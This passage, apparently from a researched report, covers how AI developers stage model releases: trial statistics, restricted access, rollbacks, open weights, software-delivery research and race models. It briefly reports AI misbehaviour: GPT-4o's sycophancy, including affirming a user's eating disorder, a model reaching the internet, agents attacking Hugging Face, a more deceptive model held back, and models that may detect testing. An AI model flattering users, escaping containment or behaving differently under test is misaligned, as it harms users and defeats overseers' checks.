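chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

If the failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the developer should expect ten cases, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million sessions has only about a 10% chance of appearing, as in a simulation of the same size. The chances at other stages, with invented numbers of sessions, are:

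| Group | Sessions | Chance that a 1-in-100,000 failure occurs | Chance that a 1-in-10-million failure occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Selected partners | 100,000 | 63% | 1% |
| A small share of users | 1 million | Over 99.99% | 10% |
| A tenth of users | 10 million | Almost 100% | 63% |

The developer also has to find out about a failure. If users report only one case in 50, the ten failures expected in the million-session trial would produce an average of 0.2 reports, leaving an 82% chance that the developer receives none. The developer would need about 15 million sessions to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one report.

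Complaint counts reflect annoying faults more than harmful ones, because people are quick to report a crash or a refusal but rarely report a wrong answer they believe or a leak of their address that they don't know about. Developers can search a sample of conversations themselves, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next.

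Other harms take longer to appear than the trial lasts. If a model writes code with a security flaw that nobody discovers for two months, a one-week trial won't reveal it. Users who come to depend on a chatbot for advice may also seem happy in the first week. A developer can contact some of the trial's users again later, or keep a comparison group on the old version for longer, but both slow down the release.

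The difficulty for small companies is that the early stages involve too few requests to measure the error rate quickly. The shoe shop's agent starts with one chat in twenty, or about five refund requests a day. By the 3/n rule, the shop would need 300 requests without a wrong payment to show that the error rate is below 1 in 100. That would take 60 days at this pace, but only six if the agent handled half the chats.

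### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is the best-known early example of a staged release. OpenAI published it in four sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The smallest had 124 million parameters and the largest about 1.5 billion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) explains that OpenAI wanted time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and wanted to give society time to adapt.

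After publishing the third size, OpenAI said that a discovery by one of its research partners, or malicious use of that model, could change its plan to publish the largest. In November 2019 it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the largest model. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat and that determined people could build a similar model themselves.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release of GPT-2 but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also released its own language model in stages. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, so the delay probably prevented little harm. The staged release did show that a developer could attach conditions to the next step. OpenAI could have stopped at any size, but because it published the weights each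 time, it could not have withdrawn the models it had already released.

### Who gets a restricted model

For some recent models, the partner stage has lasted much longer. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare before such abilities spread to less careful developers.

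Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the preview began with nearly 50 partners and that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published such a document without selling access to the model.

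Its successors stayed restricted. According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners and then became unavailable for a time. After the US government lifted export controls on the model, Anthropic restored access for some American organisations. It also limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations.

OpenAI restricted only GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous cyber skills, so ordinary customers can use the model for most work. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's Daybreak programme reserves stronger cyber abilities for vetted defenders and researchers. Compared with withholding the whole model, this approach lets more people benefit but depends on filters that can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

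Partners gain the most from restricted access because they can fix their software before attackers have an equally good tool. Their customers also benefit, without using the model. A small software company, a hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may later face the same attackers without having had that help. While Mythos 5 was available only to some American organisations, defenders elsewhere were at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to their trustworthiness.

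The head start helps only if the partners use it. If they need four months to fix their software and another company releases a comparable model after three, attackers have a month to exploit the remaining flaws.

Widening the group helps more defenders but makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, for example through a stolen password. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39%. With 200, it is about 87%. The developer can reduce this risk with better login security and by watching for unusual use.

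The developer also decides who gets a commercial advantage. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors choose the early users. Testers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. A developer may also pick partners who all use the model in similar ways, which limits what this stage can reveal. For example, two hundred organisations looking for software flaws will learn a lot about the model's hacking skills but very little about how it talks to a lonely teenager.

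### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after tests and a user trial had gone well. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals score the model's answers during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably favoured flattery. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had been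 limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI first tested the update on fixed sets of questions, called offline evaluations, and the results were generally good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old version. The users who got the update seemed to like it.

Some expert testers who had talked to the model thought it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

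OpenAI went with good numbers over a few people's impressions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

A larger trial would probably not have helped. The A/B test measured, among other things, whether users gave the answers a thumbs-up, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of feedback. Ten times as many participants would have made the company more confident in a misleading result. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first, shorter account, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time.

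The model gave irritating compliments, and OpenAI found that it could also encourage anger and impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced some of the harm. On Monday they started returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

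After the A/B test, OpenAI released the update to everyone. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of them over the weekend, roughly 25 million people would have used it, probably enough to produce the same complaints, while the other 475 million kept the old version.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also planned an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback, and said it would announce small updates and their known limitations. Its decision in 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, was consistent with the promise about blocking launches.

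### What a rollback requires

OpenAI was able to roll back its GPT-4o update because it still had the earlier version and could run it for hundreds of millions of people. To do this, a developer needs the old weights, the matching system prompt, filters and tool settings, and enough computers to serve everyone. It should also record which version produced each answer, or staff may be unable to tell whether a complaint concerns the update.

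The developer then needs monitoring that would reveal the problem. It should also decide before release what result will trigger a rollback, since people who have worked on an update for months can usually find a reason to delay one.

The shoe shop might withdraw its agent's access to refunds if three of the first 100 requests end in a wrong payment. If the true error rate is 0.6%, as in the simulation, this rule has about a 2% chance of stopping a good agent. If the true rate is 5%, it has about an 88% chance of stopping a bad one. If the shop instead withdrew access after a single wrong payment, it would nearly always stop the bad agent, but it would also stop the good one about 45% of the time.

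Some triggers should stop a system without waiting for a person. When one of OpenAI's models got onto the internet in September 2026, staff reviewed the alert quickly, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. By November OpenAI had arranged for research jobs to stop automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

A rollback replaces the model but does not undo what it has already done, such as sending emails or writing faulty code that is now in other companies' products. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X after an update. xAI took Grok offline, deleted some of the posts and changed its system prompt, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, but people had already read the posts.

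A rollback can also be difficult if customers have built products around the new version, or if the old version has a security flaw that the update fixed. Somebody may also have copied the new model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI looks for users who do this because it can't control the copy.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot roll back the release. Even if it publishes a corrected version, people who have downloaded the first one can keep using it, and those who want to misuse it have the least reason to switch. The developer also cannot monitor their use or cut off their access.

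The last test before publication therefore matters much more than it does for a model on the developer's own servers. In July 2025 OpenAI was a week away from publishing its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 when Sam Altman announced a delay, the second that summer. According to PhoneArena, he said that OpenAI needed time to run "additional safety tests" and review high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take. OpenAI published the weights in August.

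Delaying a release by a few weeks costs the same whether or not the developer can withdraw the model later, but it prevents more harm if the developer can't. Suppose a fault causes $1 million of harm a month. If the developer finds it after a month and rolls the model back, the loss is about $1 million. If the weights are public and people keep using the faulty version for three years, the loss is $36 million.

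Developers can offer a model through their own servers first and publish the weights once they have seen how people use it. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. A developer that delays publishing the weights has to protect them until then, including from any partners who receive a copy.

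Published weights also have benefits, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, mention an open letter that summer about their importance. Researchers can examine the model directly, and speakers of languages with little written text can adapt it themselves. Users also don't have to accept the developer's changes. A clinic that has tested one version thoroughly can keep it for as long as it likes, whereas a company hosting a model may replace it overnight with an update that turns out to be worse.

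## Arguments for releasing early and for waiting

Many software companies have done well by releasing products as soon as possible. Years of practice and survey research support this approach, and OpenAI has defended the early release of AI models on partly similar grounds.

### From "move fast" to continuous delivery

Facebook explained its motto "move fast and break things" in a letter to investors, quoted by Good Morning America: "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over*, quick updates and a tolerance for bugs helped the young company outmanoeuvre larger rivals such as MySpace.

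In *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth compares the company to a hiker who reaches the top of a hill, sees higher mountains and has to walk down into a valley to get to them. When Facebook was a network for college students, it risked losing them by letting everyone else in. The company was risking its own future, which is easier to defend than risking somebody else's.

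On 30 April 2014 Mark Zuckerberg announced a new motto, "move fast with stable infra", short for infrastructure. He explained that breaking things no longer made Facebook faster because its engineers had to slow down to fix the bugs (Hoffmann, 2014, *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things*). Other companies were by then building products on top of Facebook's, so a careless change could break their apps too. The Next Web (2014) reported that Facebook promised these developers it would keep its core interfaces stable for two years and fix any major bug within 48 hours. Zuckerberg still gave speed, rather than harm to users, as his reason for the change.

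The entrepreneur Eric Ries helped make early release respectable well beyond Facebook by popularising the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that lets a company find out whether anyone wants it. Someone planning an online shoe shop could post photographs of ten pairs and buy each pair from a local store when an order came in. If nobody ordered, they would have lost only an afternoon's work.

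Continuous delivery means keeping software ready for release at all times, with automated tests and many small updates instead of a few large ones. Its main advantage is that when engineers release one change at a time, they know which change to examine if a fault appears. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a fault, a release containing 50 changes has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, and engineers then have 50 changes to check.

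### What DORA found about speed and stability

The best-known evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. The report measured speed, which it calls throughput, by how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often a team releases and how fast it recovers from a failed release. It measured instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share made in response to an incident.

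DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. Its researchers sorted respondents' teams into seven groups. The two best groups, with 40% of respondents, were both faster and more stable than average. Gene Kim, who worked on the early research, recalls that companies once dared to release only about once a year, after hundreds of manual steps, and that these releases still caused chaos. By 2015, Amazon was making 136,000 releases a day.

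This is good evidence that caution and slowness are different things. It is weaker evidence that releasing sooner makes software safer, because automated tests and well-organised code probably improve both speed and stability. If so, a team that lacks them would not make its software more stable just by releasing faster. Another 15% of respondents were in teams that released slowly and deliberately and had stable systems, good products and little burnout. A further 17% had stable systems but inefficient processes that wore them out, which suggests that more procedure does not always help.

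The results on AI-assisted programming were less favorable to releasing quickly. DORA (2024) estimated that every 25% increase in the use of AI was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. Laura Tacho of the software company DX, quoted by InfoQ (2024), blamed larger batches of changes rather than bad code. Programmers who can produce more code at once tend to release more at once. DORA similarly concluded that small batches and thorough testing still matter.

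In 2025 AI use became associated with higher throughput, but it was still associated with more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, was not surprised. He told TechTarget (2025) that there is always pressure to move faster and that stability comes second.

DORA also found no support for the argument that instability matters less when teams can fix things quickly. It looked for signs that unstable releases do less damage in teams that use AI heavily, as the argument implies, and found none. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. A later DORA study, described in @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), reports that when programmers write code much faster, testing and approval become the bottleneck and have to expand too.

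These findings come from a survey taken at one point in time, in which people described their own work and could have been wrong about it. DORA itself cites a METR study in which AI tools slowed developers by 19% while they believed they were 20% faster. Still, Google sells AI tools, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the instability.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

DORA's measures depend on a team being able to undo a bad release. A release counts as a failure if it needs a rollback or a quick fix, and a team that repairs its failures within minutes scores well. This is reasonable for a slow web page, but it works much less well for a model that has helped someone break into a hospital. It doesn't work at all for published weights, which can't be recalled.

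Developers also cannot divide a new model into small changes. An engineer can read a ten-line update and test the few functions it affects, but training changes a model's weights all at once, and nobody can interpret the changes by reading them. Even modest updates can interact, as OpenAI found with the flattering version of GPT-4o. DORA's surveys covered the performance of teams, products and companies, so they contain little about harm to people who never used the software.

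The findings apply better to the ordinary software around a model. The shoe shop can change its refund limit, its instructions to the agent or a fraud check one at a time, test each change and reverse it within minutes, so frequent small releases suit this work well. A developer can also learn from DORA that automated tests and a rehearsed rollback are valuable, without accepting that it should release its next model sooner.

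### OpenAI's argument from real use

Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, it releases a series of increasingly capable systems and learns from the use of each. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of AI progress. If progress came in one sudden jump, developers could only rehearse for it and would have to treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, which OpenAI says was its approach with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers can learn most about making the next system safe from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

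Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Its staged release of GPT-2 had in fact looked much like iterative deployment. His more serious complaint, reported by Fortune (2025), is that OpenAI's document on its safety and alignment philosophy sets a burden of proof that favours release unless somebody has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The document does list alternatives for a model with unacceptable risks, such as restricting it to trusted users or releasing only its outputs, but presents them as measures OpenAI may need in the future. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, considers the document strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagrees with several of them.

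Good evidence shows that real use reveals faults that tests miss. Users exposed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend, and OpenAI's simulations badly underestimated how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator. After a long-running model failed in new ways during limited internal use, OpenAI concluded on 20 July 2026 that the experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

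But that model was not yet public, so its failures are not evidence for a wide release. OpenAI learned about them from a small group of users whose access it could pause. The benefit of adding users also falls quickly for common faults. If a fault affects one session in 1,000, the first 10,000 sessions will produce about ten examples, and another 10 million will mostly produce more of the same. Finding rare faults does take many users, but if the faults are also severe, finding them this way harms those users or people around them.

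### Time for society to adapt

OpenAI also argues that gradual releases give people time to adjust. *Our approach to AI safety*, an earlier OpenAI statement, added that people contribute more to debates about AI once they have tried it. That seems right. A teacher who has seen a chatbot write an essay can redesign the homework, which would be hard to do with only a technical description.

The argument depends on small steps with enough time between them. If a hospital needs a year to replace vulnerable equipment and a developer releases a more capable model every three months, the hospital will finish preparing for a model that is by then four generations old. Some steps are also large. OpenAI's staff saw big gains in GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills within a few days of testing. OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

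Researchers disagree about how long society has to prepare. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations adopt AI slowly, particularly for consequential work. They say a system has to work well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed.

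In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisational change. A criminal can use a new model on the day it is released, while a hospital must first find the money, buy the software and train its staff. Slow adoption therefore gives society more time to adjust to changes in employment than to changes in crime.

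### What people lose by waiting

Delaying a model's release postpones its benefits, which can be substantial if the model speeds up medical research or catches mistakes in hospitals. Amodei gives such benefits as one reason for opposing a halt to AI development, although he wants companies to slow down enough to build AI safely.

Delaying a release usually deprives people only of the new model's improvement over the one they already have. If an older model gives a programmer nine-tenths of the help that the new one would, a month's delay means the programmer loses the other tenth for a month. Most benefits are postponed, but some are lost for good, because a patient who dies in March gains nothing from a drug discovered in April. A developer that cites lives saved as a reason to hurry should be able to say which uses would save them, and could often release the model first to people who need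 it for those uses.

### Tools for defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions can reduce safety. Whether a task is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or from someone planning to steal passwords, so the model can prevent the misuse only by also refusing the legitimate request, which makes it less useful. They would therefore rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters, safer browsers and stronger checks on who buys synthetic DNA.

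Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It protects against attackers who use no AI or who use a model from another country. A good example is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long been better than people at finding certain flaws. Although anyone can download them, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because the owners of a system can examine it more thoroughly than an outsider can. Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools and found more potential security problems.

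Defenders gain only if they can repair flaws as fast as attackers find them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and they do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth. Schools, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluations before release could give defenders more time, but they think any lead will be short because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

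This is an argument for giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, rather than for releasing a model to everyone on the same day. Delaying release can also help build resilience, because strengthening a hospital's network takes months and a delay can provide some of that time. Discouragingly, the paper finds that the US federal government has done little to build resilience, partly because so many agencies and legislators would have to cooperate.

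*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that misbehaving systems would fail early tests. Its example is a robot that is told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" and breaks traffic laws or steals. The paper expects the robot's owners to shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI did roughly that with its agents, but only after the agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack supports the paper's view that such failures lead to repairs, but not its assumption that the failures will stay inside the test.

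### Objections to the precautionary principle

Sunstein's main objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle is that it forbids every option. If it bars a developer from releasing a model that could cause serious harm, it also bars delaying the release, because delay could cause serious harm too. For example, a hospital without access to the model might miss a security flaw that a thief later exploits. Drug regulators face the same difficulty, since slow approval protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks, often the new ones, and overlook others.

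Supporters of the weak form can accept all of this, because it does not require any particular measure. The European Commission's comparison of costs, for example, would take into account the patient who needs the drug. But this also means that the weak form gives little guidance. A developer following it would consider an unproven risk of biological misuse but would still not know whether to release the model.

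Sachs's version of the strong form avoids the paralysis in another way, because a developer could end the hold with evidence of the harm caused by delay. This works if whoever judges the evidence is competent and reasonably quick, but a slow or timid judge would bring back the paralysis Sunstein described.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, prefers the opposite default, which he calls permissionless innovation. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. He worries that policy designed around worst cases will prevent the best outcomes. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, applies this to most of the AI tools people use, which he calls "Boring AI". He would reserve intervention for proven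 risks at the frontier and put expiry dates on the rules. He criticises bills in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, as often as every hour, that they are talking to software. His objection is that nobody knows whether the reminders work.

Frazier's default is sensible for the shoe shop's refund agent, which shouldn't need a licence to answer questions about trainers. But the word "proven" is a problem for frontier systems, because the first conclusive proof of a danger could be a disaster. Sandbox tests can provide partial proof without causing a disaster, as the UK AI Security Institute's simulations with GPT-6 Astra did.

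Kapoor and Narayanan add a historical objection. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, fearing that criminals would use it to hide their messages. After courts and later administrations loosened the rules, encryption made online banking and shopping possible. A regulator in the early 1990s would have struggled to estimate those benefits when weighing the restrictions. But Kapoor and Narayanan mainly criticise governments that restrict what companies may release. A company that decides to test its own model for another month does not bypass a legislature, and it can reverse that decision a week later.

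### The value of waiting

Economists have a way to compare these risks when a decision is hard to reverse. In a hypothetical example, a developer could release a finished model now or test it for another month. The delay would cost $100 million in lost revenue and benefits. There is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause $20 billion in harm. If the flaw exists, the extra testing has a 60% chance of finding it, and the developer can fix it within the month.

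expected harm avoided = chance of a flaw × chance of finding and fixing it × harm

2% × 60% × $20 billion = $240 million

Waiting costs $100 million and avoids $240 million in expected harm, a net benefit of $140 million. If the chance of a flaw is only 0.5%, waiting avoids $60 million and isn't worth the cost. Waiting breaks even when the chance is about 0.83%, or one in 120. Like the estimates of misuse, these results are only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate them.

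An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits can hide the advantage of waiting. Suppose the model would bring $1 billion in benefits over its lifetime if released now:

| | Release now | Wait a month |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $1,000 million | $900 million |
| Expected harm | $400 million | $160 million |
| Balance | $600 million | $740 million |

Waiting is the better choice here, even though the benefits of releasing now exceed its expected harm. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that when a step cannot be undone and more information is coming, a calculation that ignores that information is biased towards taking the step. Arrow and Fisher were writing about the development of natural land, where a mistaken decision to build, unlike one to preserve, cannot be corrected later.

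With AI, some losses from waiting are also permanent, which weakens the comparison with land. Waiting has this value only if the developer learns something. Amodei argues that developers' actions change the odds, so he rejects comparing AI development to a roll of dice with fixed odds. In the example, a developer that spent the month on marketing would bear the $100 million cost without reducing the 2% chance.

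The calculation also shows when to stop testing. If a month of testing finds nothing, the chance that a flaw remains falls from 2% to about 0.8%. A second month with the same 60% chance of finding a remaining flaw would avoid about $97 million in expected harm, slightly less than it costs, so the developer should release. The second month's chance would probably be lower than 60%, because the testers would already have tried their best ideas.

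| Change to the example | Expected harm avoided by a month's wait | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $240 million | Yes |
| The chance of a flaw is 0.5% | $60 million | No |
| Testing finds the flaw only 20% of the time | $80 million | No |
| A quick rollback limits the harm to $1 billion | $12 million | No |
| The harm would be $100 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes |

These figures count everybody's losses, but a developer may count only its own. If it would bear a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, waiting saves it $24 million. If it also bears the whole $100 million cost of the delay, then even a developer that is neither careless nor mistaken about the risk will release now, although waiting would be better for society by $140 million. It would have to bear about 42% of the harm to break even by waiting.

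Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman examine the same problem across a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous, and society learns about the danger over time. It is usually best to adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt it too quickly. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. The result depends on society learning as time passes. If people can learn only by using the technology, some early use is worth the risk, which supports a more limited form of OpenAI's argument.

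### When to release and when to wait

The case for early release is strongest when a mistake is easy to undo and only real users can reveal it. A chatbot's tone is a good example. Testers disagree about what is irritating, a developer can restore the old version within a day, and a trial with a small share of users will usually produce complaints before much harm is done. The case for early release is weaker when a chatbot's users are in distress, because one bad conversation can do damage that restoring the old version will not repair.

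The case for waiting is strongest when the harm would be severe and permanent and testing has a good chance of finding the problem. Publishing the weights of a model with strong hacking skills is one example, because the developer cannot recall the weights and testers can measure many of those skills in a sandbox before release.

Deciding when to release a model is hardest when its risks are severe and irreversible and tests reveal little about them, perhaps because the model can detect that it is being tested. Another month of the same tests would then be mostly wasted, and a wide release would be reckless. Limiting the model to a few users and tools makes mistakes smaller and easier to reverse while the developer looks for better tests and defenders prepare. If even limited use could cause a catastrophe, the developer has to keep the model isolated until the evidence improves.

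A developer's own judgement about whether to release or wait deserves more trust when the developer would bear the harm. The shoe shop loses its own money when its agent pays a thief, so it has good reason to choose a sensible launch date. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the self-driving car company Cruise deployed more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. A crash is easy to trace to the company whose car caused it. Researchers still argue about which harms social media companies caused, and those companies have had much less reason to be careful. Harm would be just as hard to trace to a language model that makes thousands of people slightly more isolated, or saves a burglar an hour of research.

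## Competition, shortened testing and common rules

A developer that believes in careful testing may still hurry because it expects a rival to release first. Suppose two companies each have a finished model and can either release it now or test it for another month. This table gives invented profits in millions of dollars, with the first company's profit first:

| | Second company waits | Second company releases |
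|---|---|---|
| First company waits | 80, 80 | 20, 100 |
| First company releases | 100, 20 | 50, 50 |

If the second company waits, the first earns 100 by releasing now and 80 by waiting. If the second releases now, the first earns 50 by releasing too and 20 by waiting. The first therefore earns more by releasing in either case, and the same is true for the second. Both release and earn 50 each, although they would have earned 80 each by waiting. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless, since each may sincerely believe that it is the more careful of the two and that customers would be worse off with only the other's model.

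### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

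The number μ measures how much skill matters. Cutting precautions can easily win a team the race when μ is small, but it gains the team little when μ is large, because differences in capability then usually decide the outcome.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

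s × e/μ = 1/n

s = μ/(e × n)

If the answer is above 1, every team takes full precautions. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity, e, removes the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five.

This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Teams could reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others' cuts.

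The most surprising result concerns information. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

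More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, share discoveries and agree on common aims.

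### What the model leaves out

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not useful as forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and one choice of safety level. In reality, companies release several AI systems a year and can learn from each, and a company in third place can also cause a disaster. The model also leaves out customers who leave a careless company, courts that order it to pay damages and laws that delay its releases.

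*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts all firms equally. A company that expects most of the damage to fall on other people has even less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

Precautions do not always slow development, since good monitoring can save engineers weeks of searching for a fault. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that rivalry will reduce spending on safety even if that spending adds some speed, as long as a dollar spent elsewhere adds more.

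More recent models let companies change their speed over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Firms that are level with each other may both pause while their capabilities are only somewhat ahead of what safety research can handle, but race if their capabilities get too far ahead of it. Restraint is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, safety research is faster and the firms care more about the future. However, even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI, both firms may still race simply because each expects the other to.

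*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. The second applies to a developer that bears only a tenth of the damage from its own release. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would reduce that part of the incentive, but each company would still want to arrive first.

### How long testers get

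Two newspaper reports are the best-known evidence that competition has shortened testing, and both rely heavily on unnamed sources. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. People familiar with the work said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. An unnamed member of the testing team said the schedule had been tight but had left enough time to finish the tests. OpenAI's spokeswoman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied that the company had cut corners.

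In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models. Some expected to have less than a week with o3, which was due out that month. A person who had tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release said they had been given six months, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and that automated tests had made the work faster.

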